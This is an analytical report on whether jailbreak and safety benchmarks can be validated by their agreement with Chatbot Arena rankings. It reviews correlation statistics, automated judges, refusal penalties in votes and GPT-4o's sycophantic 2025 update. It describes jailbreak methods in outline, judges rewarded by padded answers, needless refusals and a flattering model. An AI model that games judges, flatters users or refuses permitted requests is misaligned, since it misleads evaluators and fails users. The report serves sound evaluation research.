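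Human judgments are also noisy. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that even an automatic score that perfectly predicted people's true average opinion would correlate imperfectly with the opinions researchers collect. Deutsch and colleagues ranked summarisers by people's ratings of up to 100 summaries each, and two rankings based on different random samples of those ratings had a tau of only 0.8 to 0.85. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between one version of ROUGE and human ratings ran from −0.09 to 0.84. Automatically scoring the systems on every available article, instead of the hundred or so that people had rated, narrowed such intervals by half on one dataset but by only 16% on another. Most of the remaining noise came from the human ratings, which more automatic scoring could not fix.

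All this assumes that the errors are independent. An error that both measures share, such as a bias toward polite, tidy answers, raises the correlation instead.

### When both rankings follow ability

Two measures can also agree because a third thing drives them both. For language models, the obvious candidate is general ability, which researchers summarize in a capability score, a single number extracted from many ability benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that such a score had a correlation of 0.62 with Arena and 0.81 with TruthfulQA. Developers often present TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as a safety test.

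If capability is the only thing that a safety score and Arena have in common, the correlation between them should be about the product of the two figures:

0.81 × 0.62 ≈ 0.50

A model whose capability is one standard deviation above average has an expected safety score 0.81 standard deviations above average and an expected Arena score 0.62 above. More capable models therefore tend to do well on both. A laboratory might report the resulting correlation of 0.50 as moderate support for its safety test.

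The partial correlation estimates how much agreement is left after allowing for capability. With S for the safety score, A for Arena and C for capability, it is

r(SA given C) = (r(SA) − r(SC) × r(AC)) / √((1 − r(SC)²) × (1 − r(AC)²))

With the figures above, the denominator is √(0.344 × 0.616), or 0.46. An observed correlation of 0.50 gives a partial correlation of zero. An observed correlation of 0.70 gives (0.70 − 0.50)/0.46, or about 0.43, so more than capability is involved in the agreement. But if that 0.43 came from nine models, its 95% interval would run from about −0.42 to 0.88, a range that includes moderate negative correlations, zero and strong positive ones. Separating safety from capability requires many more models than the studies above compared.

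If a safety score with these figures correlated 0.917 with Arena, the partial correlation would still be 0.90, so capability could not be the main explanation. Safety might not be the explanation either, because the formula removes only the effect of a cause that someone has measured and put into it. A developer's wealth, for example, could still raise both scores.

Controlling for capability doesn't completely remove its effect if the capability measurement is noisy. In the example where capability is the only common factor, a capability score with a reliability of 0.8 would leave a partial correlation of about 0.18 when it should be zero. The correction can also remove too much, because a model may need some ability to recognise a harmful request in disguise. In that case, removing everything related to capability also removes a real part of safety. A partial correlation is best read alongside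 the plain one, with a stated view of how ability and safety are connected.

### Rankings and single answers

Agreement between rankings is different from agreement on single answers. For example, people and an automated judge might both read 100 answers from each of three models, X, Y and Z, and mark the harmful ones.

| What the judge does | Harmful according to people (X, Y, Z) | Harmful according to the judge (X, Y, Z) | Same verdict on single answers | Spearman correlation |
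|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks only answers that people found harmless | 10, 20, 30 | 10, 20, 30 | 180 of 300 (60%) | 1 |
| Differs from people on four answers | 20, 21, 22 | 22, 21, 20 | 296 of 300 (99%) | −1 |

The judge in the top row misses every harmful answer and still ranks the models perfectly. The judge in the bottom row is nearly always right, but the models are so close that four disagreements reverse their order. Both cases are extreme, but milder versions are common. Averaging over many answers cancels random errors, so a mediocre judge can rank models well if they are far enough apart.

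In *Auto-Arena*, two randomly chosen judges agreed with each other on the verdict of a battle only 64% of the time after discussing it, yet the ranking correlated 0.917 with Arena's. Gao and colleagues also found that a judge's accuracy on single answers does not reliably predict how well it ranks models. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018), an earlier study of computer-generated text, likewise found very different results for whole systems and single sentences.

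A correlation with Arena's ranking doesn't show that a judge is right about each answer, which a company needs if it uses the judge to block harmful answers before users see them. But someone who only wants to rank a dozen models can tolerate many wrong verdicts, as long as the errors don't favour particular models.

### What a low correlation means

A low correlation with Arena may mean that the safety test is bad. Random scores would not correlate with any ranking, and a test with too few prompts or an erratic judge produces nearly random scores. But a good test would also have a low correlation with Arena if resistance to misuse has little to do with which answers people like.

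*Benchmark^2* (2026) counts agreement with other benchmarks in the same field as a mark of quality, and rates an average tau below 0.4 as low consistency. This makes sense for two tests of mathematics, but applying it to a safety test and Arena would penalise the test for measuring something new. Perlitz and colleagues note that people who build a benchmark for a distinct trait may aim to show that it disagrees with existing ones. But Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation with capability doesn't settle whether a benchmark is good.

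A correlation near zero can hide a positive relationship. Ren and colleagues found that scores on one jailbreak test had a correlation of −0.43 with capability, so more capable models tended to resist it less. Since Arena scores have a correlation of 0.62 with capability, capability alone would produce a correlation of about −0.27 between the test and Arena. If the observed correlation were zero instead, the partial correlation controlling for capability would be 0.38, and something other than capability would be making the two rankings more similar.

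Two rankings can disagree both because the scores are close together and because the tests measure different things. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked 21 language models by how well they judge answers. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on the MT-Bench benchmark and 19th on JudgeBench. This was partly because the 21 MT-Bench scores were so close that tiny differences moved a judge several places. It was also because MT-Bench measures agreement with people's preferences, while JudgeBench measures whether the judge picks the objectively correct answer.

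A laboratory can check whether noise in its safety test could explain the disagreement with Arena by repeating the test with fresh prompts. If the new ranking of models doesn't match the old one, noise is enough to explain the disagreement. If the two safety rankings do match, noise in the test isn't the explanation, and the laboratory can then compare the scores with expert attackers' results.

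## Do automated scores agree with Arena, and do safety scores?

Automated tests of general answer quality were the first to be checked against Arena. Their developers wanted a cheap substitute for human votes, so they had reason to show that their rankings matched the votes, and several reported correlations of about 0.9. Far fewer comparisons exist for safety scores, and their results range from strong agreement to none, depending on what kind of safety the test measures.

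### How agreement with Arena became the usual proof

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) presented Arena and an automated stand-in for it, MT-Bench. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing, role play, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 either picks the better of two answers or grades each answer out of ten.

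To test whether GPT-4's verdicts could replace people's, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models. They also sampled 3,000 of the 30,000 votes Arena received in its first month. They then calculated how often GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person. For MT-Bench, the table shows results for the opening questions, not the follow-ups.

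| Who is compared | Agreement, ties left out | Agreement, ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, on MT-Bench | 85% | 66% |
| Two people, on MT-Bench | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-4 and an Arena voter | 87% | 64% |
| Two judges choosing at random | 50% | 33% |

The study's best-known result, agreement of over 80%, comes from the middle column, which excludes all ties, more than a third of the comparisons. Ties include cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. With ties counted, agreement falls to about two thirds. Either way, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, which is as much agreement as we could expect from a substitute for human voters.

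None of this evidence concerned safety. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their work "emphasizes helpfulness but largely neglects safety". They expected similar methods to work for honesty and harmlessness if the judge's instructions were changed, but did not test this.

Later tests compared whole rankings instead of single votes. AlpacaEval uses a strong model to choose the better of two answers, one from the model under test and one from a fixed reference model. Arena-Hard works similarly but has a five-point scale, from much worse to much better, and harder prompts, which an automated pipeline selects from those Arena's visitors typed. Zhao and colleagues put the cost of testing one model at about $10 for AlpacaEval or MT-Bench and $25 for Arena-Hard. Ranking a new model on Arena took thousands of votes. By 2025, according to Gao and colleagues, such automated tests had reached correlations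 of around 0.95 with Arena, and developers were using them to build and compare new models.

Arena is a reasonable criterion for these tests because they are meant to predict which answers people prefer, and Arena records those preferences. Arena-Hard even takes its prompts from Arena's visitors. A jailbreak test has a different purpose and very different prompts, so the success of these tests doesn't show that agreement with Arena would validate it.

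### Auto-Arena's lead over its rivals

In Auto-Arena, Zhao and colleagues used models instead of Arena's visitors both to write the questions and to judge the answers. One model writes questions, and two others debate each question over three rounds, criticising each other's answers and asking follow-ups. A committee of five models, none from the contestants' own families, then picks the winner. The resulting ranking of nine models had a correlation of 0.917 with Arena's. Among the six existing tests that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison, Arena-Hard had the highest correlation, at 0.857, and they concluded that Auto-Arena had beaten the best previous result by six points.

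The comparison is less even than it looks. For nine models without ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − Σd²/120, and the sum of squared rank differences is always an even whole number. Working backwards from the published correlations gives the sum that each would need:

| Test | Published correlation with Arena | Sum of squared rank differences needed for nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-Arena | 0.9167 | 10.0 |
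| Arena-Hard | 0.8571 | 17.1 |
| MT-Bench | 0.8286 | 20.6 |
| AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | 0.8214 | 21.4 |
| MMLU | 0.5636 | 52.4 |
| GPQA | 0.3684 | 75.8 |
| OpenLLM Leaderboard | −0.1539 | 138.5 |

Of the reported correlations, only Auto-Arena's own is possible for nine models without ties. Ties could explain some of the others, but the figures for Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval exactly match seven untied models whose squared rank differences sum to 8 and 10. MT-Bench's figure fits six models with a sum of 6. *Auto-Arena* also mentions a primary experiment with seven models in an appendix, although its main text describes nine. Zhao and colleagues probably calculated each rival benchmark's correlation using only the models that already had a published score on it.

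If Arena-Hard's 0.857 comes from seven models, its 95% interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.98. This range includes Auto-Arena's result, so the six-point lead is not good evidence that Auto-Arena agrees better with human voters.

When Zhao and colleagues extended the list to 15 models, Auto-Arena's correlation with Arena barely changed, but Arena-Hard's dropped to 0.45. The correlation for GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science questions, rose from 0.37 to 0.63. In the 2025 re-evaluation by Gao and colleagues, the set-up closest to Arena-Hard's own had a correlation of 0.89 on 18 models. A single published correlation is therefore weak evidence of how well a test will agree with Arena on a different list of models.

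### Which design choices raise the correlation

Gao and colleagues studied why some automated tests agree with Arena better than others. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard differ in both their prompts and their rating scales, so comparing their published results can't show which of the two affects agreement. Gao and colleagues therefore varied one component at a time, using 12 models as judges.

With GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Arena-Hard's prompts gave a higher correlation than AlpacaEval's in all 24 comparisons. There were exceptions with weaker judges, although Gao and colleagues say Arena-Hard's prompts always gave the higher correlation in their results. When Llama 3.1 70B graded answers one at a time and the grades were turned into wins and losses, AlpacaEval's prompts gave a correlation of 0.88 and Arena-Hard's gave 0.72.

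The choice of judge mattered even more. When judges picked the better of two answers to Arena-Hard's prompts, GPT-4o reached 0.94 and Llama 3.1 70B 0.93, compared with 0.66 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.28 for Llama 2 7B.

Finer rating scales usually lowered agreement with Arena. On AlpacaEval's prompts, GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.66 when it used a five-point scale instead of naming the better answer. Gao and colleagues suspect that weaker judges in particular struggle with the more complicated instructions. Arena-Hard uses the five-point scale, so its better prompts may have offset the effect of a worse rating method.

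How verdicts were combined mattered mainly for weak judges, which gave almost every answer the same grade. Averaging such grades loses the small differences between models. Llama 3.1 70B's average grades on AlpacaEval's prompts had a correlation of 0.56 with Arena, but counting which model got the higher grade on each prompt raised this to 0.88. Averaging worked well for GPT-4o, whose average grades for single answers to Arena-Hard's prompts had the highest correlation among the main results, 0.96.

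Comparing every pair of 18 models, in both orders, takes 306 verdicts per prompt. Comparing each model only with a reference model takes a small fraction of that, and with strong judges the correlation was about the same. For a fixed budget, adding prompts worked better than making more comparisons on each prompt.

These results help anyone who wants to predict Arena's ranking, but they also show how much a tester can raise the correlation by adjusting the test. If a safety laboratory tried several judges and sets of prompts and kept the combination that agreed best with Arena, it would be selecting for whatever Arena's visitors like, whether or not that relates to harm. The agreement would then be a result of the selection, so it couldn't be evidence that the test measures safety.

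### Higher scores without more information

An automated judge that agrees with people about ordinary answers may still reward answers designed to exploit its weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 23 MT-Bench answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded copy in front of the original, so a list of five points became a list of ten. As judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two.

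Those judges date from 2023, and GPT-4's result shows that even then they did not all share the weakness equally. AlpacaEval's developers later added a correction for length, and Zhao and colleagues' comparison uses the corrected version. But length is only one feature that can raise an answer's score without making the answer more informative.

Training can also raise a score much faster than it adds knowledge. Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a model that had not yet learned to chat, on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. They concluded that a model can quickly learn a style GPT-4 prefers from a small set of good conversations. Some of the gain was surely real, since being able to hold a conversation makes a model more useful. Still, a correlation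 calculated on models that weren't trained for a test is poor evidence about models trained for it.

### Is this argument common in safety testing?

No well-known jailbreak test appears to cite agreement with Arena as proof of its validity, so the practice is probably rare among adversarial safety tests. The argument mainly extends what people do with quality tests. Researchers have compared safety scores with Arena or with general ability for other reasons. Ren and colleagues wanted to find out whether safety tests measure anything besides ability, and the French company Giskard wanted to know whether popular models are also safer. Their results can still show what to expect if someone does offer Arena agreement as proof.

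### Safety scores and general ability in 2024

Ren and colleagues first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score. They collected the models' results on 12 ability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. That combination captured 70.8% of the variation in the results, and a model's position along it was its capability score. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama 2 7B scored −1.86 and the very small Qwen 1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

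Next, they took scores from many safety tests, reversed them where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated each test's Spearman correlation with the capability score. They also calculated its correlation with the amount of computation used in training, which they could estimate for 21 of the models. The table gives some of the results.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
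|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 rates its answers highly | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Arena | Visitors prefer its answers | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | Resists strings of odd characters | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks that people wrote | −0.31 | −0.15 |
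| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | Resists jailbreaks that a model wrote | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Ren and colleagues define safetywashing as presenting a gain in a model's ability as a gain in safety. They estimate that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined make this possible, because larger models trained on more data tend to score better on them anyway. They include Arena and MT-Bench in this group because developers often describe matching human preferences as "alignment", meaning that a model does what people want.

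Arena's correlation of 0.62 with the capability score is high but leaves room for other influences. Ren and colleagues compare it with the average correlation between two ability benchmarks, 0.675. The benchmarks' own correlation with the capability score is a more demanding comparison. If the score captures 70.8% of the benchmarks' variation, that correlation is typically about √0.708, or 0.84. The benchmarks have an advantage because they were used to compute the score, but the gap suggests that Arena's voters respond to more than ability.

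A high correlation also doesn't prove that a test measures only ability, since a developer's wealth could raise both scores. Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety property improves whenever models become more capable, researchers may do more good by working on problems that greater ability won't fix.

A test's name is a poor guide to how strongly its scores correlate with capability. ANLI and AdvGLUE are both adversarial tests, but their correlations with capability were 0.82 and 0.66. ANLI consists of language puzzles chosen because earlier models got them wrong, and AdvGLUE adds typing errors, paraphrases and similar changes to ordinary language tasks. Neither includes harmful requests. Within BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation was −0.37 for questions that lack the information needed to answer them and 0.77 for questions that supply it. Developers have still reported scores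 on the second kind as a safety measure.

### What the negative correlations mean for a jailbreak test

Scores on all three sets of jailbreaks correlated negatively with capability. A higher score means the model resisted more attacks, so more capable models tended to resist fewer. The set most like the automated tests in this report, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, had the most negative correlation. In that method, one model writes a jailbreak, tries variations and keeps the promising ones. But Ren and colleagues used attacks prepared in advance, so none was adjusted to the model being tested.

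More capable models rank higher on Arena, but they scored lower on these three jailbreak tests. A laboratory whose own jailbreak test behaves the same way should therefore expect little agreement with Arena's ranking, or even some disagreement.

The figures also set a limit on the agreement. A partial correlation can't be greater than 1, so with S for the safety score, A for Arena and C for capability, the correlation between S and A can be at most

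r(SC) × r(AC) + √((1 − r(SC)²) × (1 − r(AC)²))

For Tree of Attacks with Pruning, the limit is −0.27 + 0.71, or 0.44. It is 0.55 for the human jailbreaks and 0.58 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. These limits are exact if all the correlations come from the same models.

Conversely, if Arena's correlation with capability is 0.62, any score that correlates at 0.9 with Arena must correlate at 0.22 or more with capability. A jailbreak test that agreed so well with Arena on these models would tend to give more capable models higher scores, unlike any of Ren and colleagues' three jailbreak sets. It might still be a good test, but its developers would need to explain the difference, for example by showing that their judge wasn't scoring answers higher for being well written.

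The negative correlations are uncertain. With 26 models, the 95% interval for Tree of Attacks with Pruning runs from about −0.71 to −0.04, and the intervals for the other two sets include zero. All three intervals are also too narrow, because models from the same family are not independent. These results are therefore good evidence against a strong positive relationship between jailbreak resistance and capability in this group, but much weaker evidence for a negative one.

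The relationship may also be different for newer models. Ren and colleagues' study dates from 2024, and its models are far weaker than today's. *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a competition in which people attacked a range of models. Models with higher GPQA scores tended to resist the attacks slightly better. The speaker attributes the progress in resisting jailbreaks to effort and investment, not to models becoming smarter. If so, the correlation could be positive or negative, depending on which developers had made the effort.

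The attacker's ability could also change the sign of the correlation. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models because they expected that familiar attacks might stop working once targets became more capable than their attackers. An automated test that keeps the same attacker for years could have this problem. New models would get better safety scores partly because they were more capable than the attacker, and they would probably also do well on Arena. The correlation between the two rankings would rise, but the new models might be no safer against a stronger attacker.

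### A direct comparison with Arena ratings

Giskard, which sells security testing for AI systems, runs a benchmark called Phare that covers hallucination (stating false things as fact), bias, harmful advice and jailbreaks in English, French and Spanish. Its research partners and funders include Google DeepMind and the European Union. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version that tested 17 models and did not include jailbreaks. For most of the hallucination tests and for harmful advice, three language models judge each answer and the majority decides. People also checked about 100 answers for each part of the test.

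*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), which presented the first results from the Phare benchmark, reported that the models at the top of Arena's ranking were not necessarily the most resistant to hallucination. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025), which presented the second version in December 2025, compared several kinds of safety score with Arena ratings. It found a strong relationship for factual accuracy, almost none for resistance to misinformation and none for bias. It describes these results only in words, without correlations, so readers can't tell how strong the relationship for factual accuracy is.

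The contrast between the accuracy and misinformation scores is especially informative because both belong to the hallucination part of the benchmark. Both also use the same three-judge procedure, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain their different results. The accuracy questions ask about real facts from sources such as Wikipedia and established newspapers. The misinformation questions contain a false premise, often taken from a satirical website. One asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party wins an election. A model with good factual knowledge can still fail by inventing details to suit the question, as one did when it described a secret agreement between France and Italy.

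Berenstein suggests that Arena's voters may prefer models that don't contradict them, which would help explain why the misinformation score showed no relationship with Arena. Both scores sound like measures of honesty, but their relationships with Arena were very different. A laboratory that combined them into one score could get moderate agreement with Arena, all or nearly all of it from the accuracy questions.

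The result for bias is harder to interpret. Phare has a model write many stories and looks for patterns, such as particular jobs going mostly to men. It then describes the patterns to the same model and has it classify each one as a harmful stereotype or not. The score is the share of patterns not classified as harmful stereotypes. A model can therefore score well either by writing stories without stereotypes or by failing to recognise the stereotypes it has written, so the score might not agree with a sound measure of bias either.

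Giskard's *In-depth Analysis*, a page of charts covering more than 50 models, plots safety against Arena ratings and gives an R² of 0.01 for the trend line. R² is the square of the correlation, so the correlation is about 0.1 or −0.1, which chance could easily produce with 50 models. Giskard doesn't tie the R² to one kind of safety, so the figure doesn't show how bias or jailbreak scores relate to Arena ratings.

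### Jailbreaks in Phare

Phare's jailbreak part tests known attacks with about 4,600 prompts, according to Giskard's *Methodology*. Some attacks hide instructions in the text a model reads, some present a harmful request as something legitimate, such as academic work, and others encode the request so that the model has to decode it before answering.

Berenstein contradicts himself about the encoded attacks. He reports that less capable models resist them better, probably because these models can't decode them, but he also lists encoded jailbreaks among the areas where more capable models are safer. That list also includes resistance to misinformation, although elsewhere in the same post he reports almost no relationship between misinformation resistance and Arena ratings.

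The charts support the first version. Next to the comparison with Arena ratings, Giskard writes that more capable models are generally safer, except against encoded jailbreaks. It makes the same exception for larger models and gives the same reason, that they are better at decoding. So the sentence saying that more capable models resist encoded attacks better is probably a mistake.

Berenstein similarly suggests that small models that resist complicated role-playing jailbreaks may not understand them. The negative correlations in Ren and colleagues' study may have a similar cause, at least in part, although odd strings of characters don't need decoding in the same way. A tester can check for this by asking each model to decode harmless messages, then comparing jailbreak scores only among the models that succeed.

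Across all jailbreaks, a model's developer mattered more than its size. Berenstein found no meaningful correlation between size and resistance, but every Anthropic model resisted more than 75% of the attacks, while every Google model except Gemini 3.0 Pro resisted fewer than half, some as few as 27%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better against requests disguised as legitimate work, though Berenstein cautions that this may be due to other changes in their training.

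Phare has grown to 71 models, and the gap between developers is widening, according to Giskard's *Choosing safer LLMs*, the announcement of a July 2026 event. Large differences between developers make any correlation between jailbreak scores and Arena sensitive to the choice of models. Adding several well-liked models from one developer would lower the correlation if their jailbreak resistance were weak and raise it if it were strong, even if the test and the voters stayed the same.

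## Do Arena votes reward safe answers, and is the ranking a stable yardstick?

A safety test can agree with Arena for the right reason only if Arena's voters tend to prefer safer models. The best-studied evidence is how voters treat refusals, which are easy to recognise in a record of votes. Pasch (2025) looked for refusals in a public set of 57,477 Arena comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*.

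Pasch kept the 49,938 comparisons with only one prompt, because longer conversations might include attempts to get round a refusal. A classifier then sorted the answers into five categories. These included ethical refusals, where the model declines because a request is illegal, harmful or inappropriate; technical refusals, where it lacks the data or the ability, for example to give today's gold price; and disclaimers, where it voices a reservation but still answers at least in part. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand to train and test the classifier, which classified 88% of the test answers correctly.

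| Kind of answer | Number | Won | Lost | Neither preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

The 8% win rate for ethical refusals includes pairs in which the other model also refused. When the other model gave an ordinary answer, an ethical refusal won only 4% of the time.

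Models that often refuse might also write worse answers in general, which would make refusals look more unpopular than they are. Pasch therefore ran a second analysis that controlled for the models involved, the length of both answers and how closely each answer's content matched the prompt. Ethical refusals still had a win rate 37 percentage points lower than ordinary answers, and technical refusals had one 21 points lower. Pasch suggests that people see a technical refusal as a limit of the machine but feel judged by an ethical one. Arena doesn't record voters' reasons, so this explanation is a guess.

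The penalty for each refusal is large, but ethical refusals made up less than 3% of the answers. Suppose two models are equally good, except that one refuses 1% of Arena's prompts on ethical grounds and the other refuses 5%. By Pasch's estimates, each refusal lowers a model's expected score by about 0.35 of a win, counting a tie as half a win. The extra refusals would lower the second model's expected share of wins against the first from 50% to about 48.6%. That is a gap of about 10 points on Arena's scale, where 400 points means odds of ten to one. A cautious model might lose a few places among close rivals, but clearly better answers to ordinary questions would make up for it.

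### Were the refusals necessary?

Voters may have been right to reject many of these refusals. Pasch ran the prompts behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flags text on subjects such as violence, hate, self-harm and illegal activity. It left 70% of them unflagged. The unflagged prompts often asked for light-hearted jokes or ways to cheat in a video game, and it is reasonable for voters to mark a model down for refusing to tell a joke.

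Refusals did somewhat better on prompts the filter had flagged, winning 11% and losing 43% of comparisons, compared with 7% and 55% on unflagged prompts. On prompts about illegal activity, they won 15% and lost 34%. But they won only 5% on prompts flagged for violence, a category that Pasch says doesn't cover illegal content.

Needless refusals therefore explain part of the penalty but probably not all of it, since even on prompts about illegal activity, a refusal lost more than twice as often as it won. We also don't know what the winning answers contained. Some may have been working instructions for a crime, but others may have been harmless discussions that were more useful than a refusal, and voters who preferred those weren't choosing danger over safety.

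Under either explanation, a laboratory has little reason to expect its jailbreak score to agree with Arena. If the refusals were needless, the votes against them measure over-caution, which an attack success rate does not measure. If they were necessary, the votes penalise safe behaviour.

### How people react to different kinds of refusal

The penalty also varies with the wording of the refusal. Among ethical refusals, those one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher, and those closer in meaning to the prompt also did slightly better. Pasch points out that longer refusals often explain the decision or offer an alternative. But an explanation can still annoy people. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which analyses 3,200 answers, found that most models justified their refusals on ethical grounds and shifted the blame onto the user.

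An experiment can isolate the effect of a refusal's style better than votes can, because the researchers control which answers people see. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people in the United States eight requests each, with a motive for each request. For example, a request for classic jokes might come from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone looking for jokes to use against a particular group. For each request, participants read an answer in one of five styles, from flat refusal to full compliance, and rated it for qualities such as helpfulness, appropriateness and frustration.

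Participants liked full compliance best, whether they were playing someone with an innocent or a malicious motive. They next preferred partial compliance, which gives general information on the topic without actionable details and without saying "I can't". It drew less than half as much dislike as a flat refusal. Motive had almost no effect on the ratings overall, although participants reacted worse to a refusal when the motive was malicious.

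The participants were role-playing, and the researchers had screened every answer for harmful content, so the experiment can't show whether people approve of dangerous answers. But it suggests that approval depends far more on how a model responds than on whether the request deserved a refusal. A model that switched from flat refusals to partial compliance might rise on Arena without giving attackers anything useful. Its safety score would stay the same as long as the judge didn't count a cooperative tone as a successful attack.

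*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used Arena data to model whether users make risky requests and which model's answer they choose. It found that proprietary models gave better answers overall but refused more often, which allowed weaker open models to compete on risky prompts. A vote for the weaker model on those prompts may only mean that it was willing to answer.

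Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether refusals make users leave. People who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model does, so simply comparing refused users with the rest would exaggerate the effect. Models generate text with some randomness, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev avoided this bias by comparing how often users sent another message in each case.

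He studied 15 models in 19 combinations of model and conversation log, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those 13, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The largest drop was for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and two later versions had drops of 13 and then 10 points. Adjusting for prompts changed some estimates a lot. For Koala-13B, it reduced a raw gap of 21 points to 3.

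Kireyev notes that Pasch's study of votes does not make this kind of causal adjustment. But the problem is less serious for votes because both models in an Arena battle answer the same prompt.

Sending another message is also a poor sign of approval. In one of the logs, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal by GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated or escalated the refused request. And if someone asks for something dangerous and gives up after a refusal, the refusal has worked, even though the company may lose a user.

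### Voters and automated judges disagree about refusals

In a second study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) gave the same Arena comparisons to two automated judges and asked which answer was better. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge and 27% with Llama 3 70B, compared with 8% among voters.

Ties account for part of this gap. Voters preferred neither answer in 41% of the comparisons involving an ethical refusal, compared with 19% for GPT-4o and 15% for Llama 3 70B. A judge that declares fewer ties will award more wins to every kind of answer. The table excludes ties and shows each kind of answer's share of the remaining verdicts, calculated from Pasch's rounded percentages.

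| Kind of answer | Arena voters | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

Voters and judges treated ordinary answers almost identically and technical refusals fairly similarly, but ethical refusals did more than twice as well with the judges as with the voters. Voters were harsher on ethical refusals than on technical ones, while both judges were harsher on technical refusals.

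Pasch calls this a moderation bias and suspects that it comes from the judges' own safety training, though he didn't test this. He takes no position on whether the voters or the judges are right. Automated judges don't favour every form of caution. Zheng, Hu and colleagues tested five reward models, which score answers during a model's training, and GPT-4o as a judge. Among the alternatives to full compliance, people liked partial compliance best, but these judges often scored it lowest.

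The high agreement between GPT-4 and Arena voters in the original MT-Bench study does not guarantee that a judge will share voters' views of refusals. Most Arena answers are not refusals, so disagreement about refusals would barely lower a judge's correlation with the ranking. In a jailbreak test, most of the answers can be refusals. The judge must also decide whether an answer is harmful rather than which of two answers is better, so it can make different mistakes.

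### Why Arena contains few attacks

Voters can reward safety only on prompts that raise a safety issue, and Arena has few of those. Chiang and colleagues expected its users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. They sorted the prompts into 600 topics, including poetry, coding, mathematics and medical questions, and the largest topic made up only about 1% of them.

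OpenAI's moderation filter flagged only 3% of requests, and Chiang and colleagues don't say whether the flagged conversations counted towards the ranking. When Pasch later ran OpenAI's filter on the public data, it flagged hundreds of prompts, so the site's operators had not removed all such material.

Even if every flagged conversation counts, only 3% of conversations are flagged, which limits how much safety can affect a model's position. Suppose a model loses every comparison on flagged prompts and does as well as its opponents on the rest. Its expected share of wins falls from 50% to 48.5%, which is again about 10 points on Arena's scale. Many flagged prompts are also probably plain requests for forbidden content rather than jailbreaks.

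People who attack the models may not vote for the safer one. Someone who uses a jailbreak to get instructions for a crime will probably vote for a model that provides them over one that refuses. A researcher testing the models' defences might see the same two answers and vote for the refusal. The voting record doesn't show which motive a voter had.

Chiang and colleagues, who built Arena, wrote that evaluating safety would need a parallel mechanism. Using Arena to validate a safety test therefore goes beyond what they said it measured.

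### An update that users liked too much

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, so OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after its release.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that it had added, among other changes, a training signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, the usual tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial seemed to like it.

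OpenAI treated this as a safety problem. A model can harm people by confirming their doubts, feeding their anger or encouraging impulsive decisions, especially if they rely on it for emotional support. A jailbreak test would probably have missed the problem too, since the users were not trying to attack the model.

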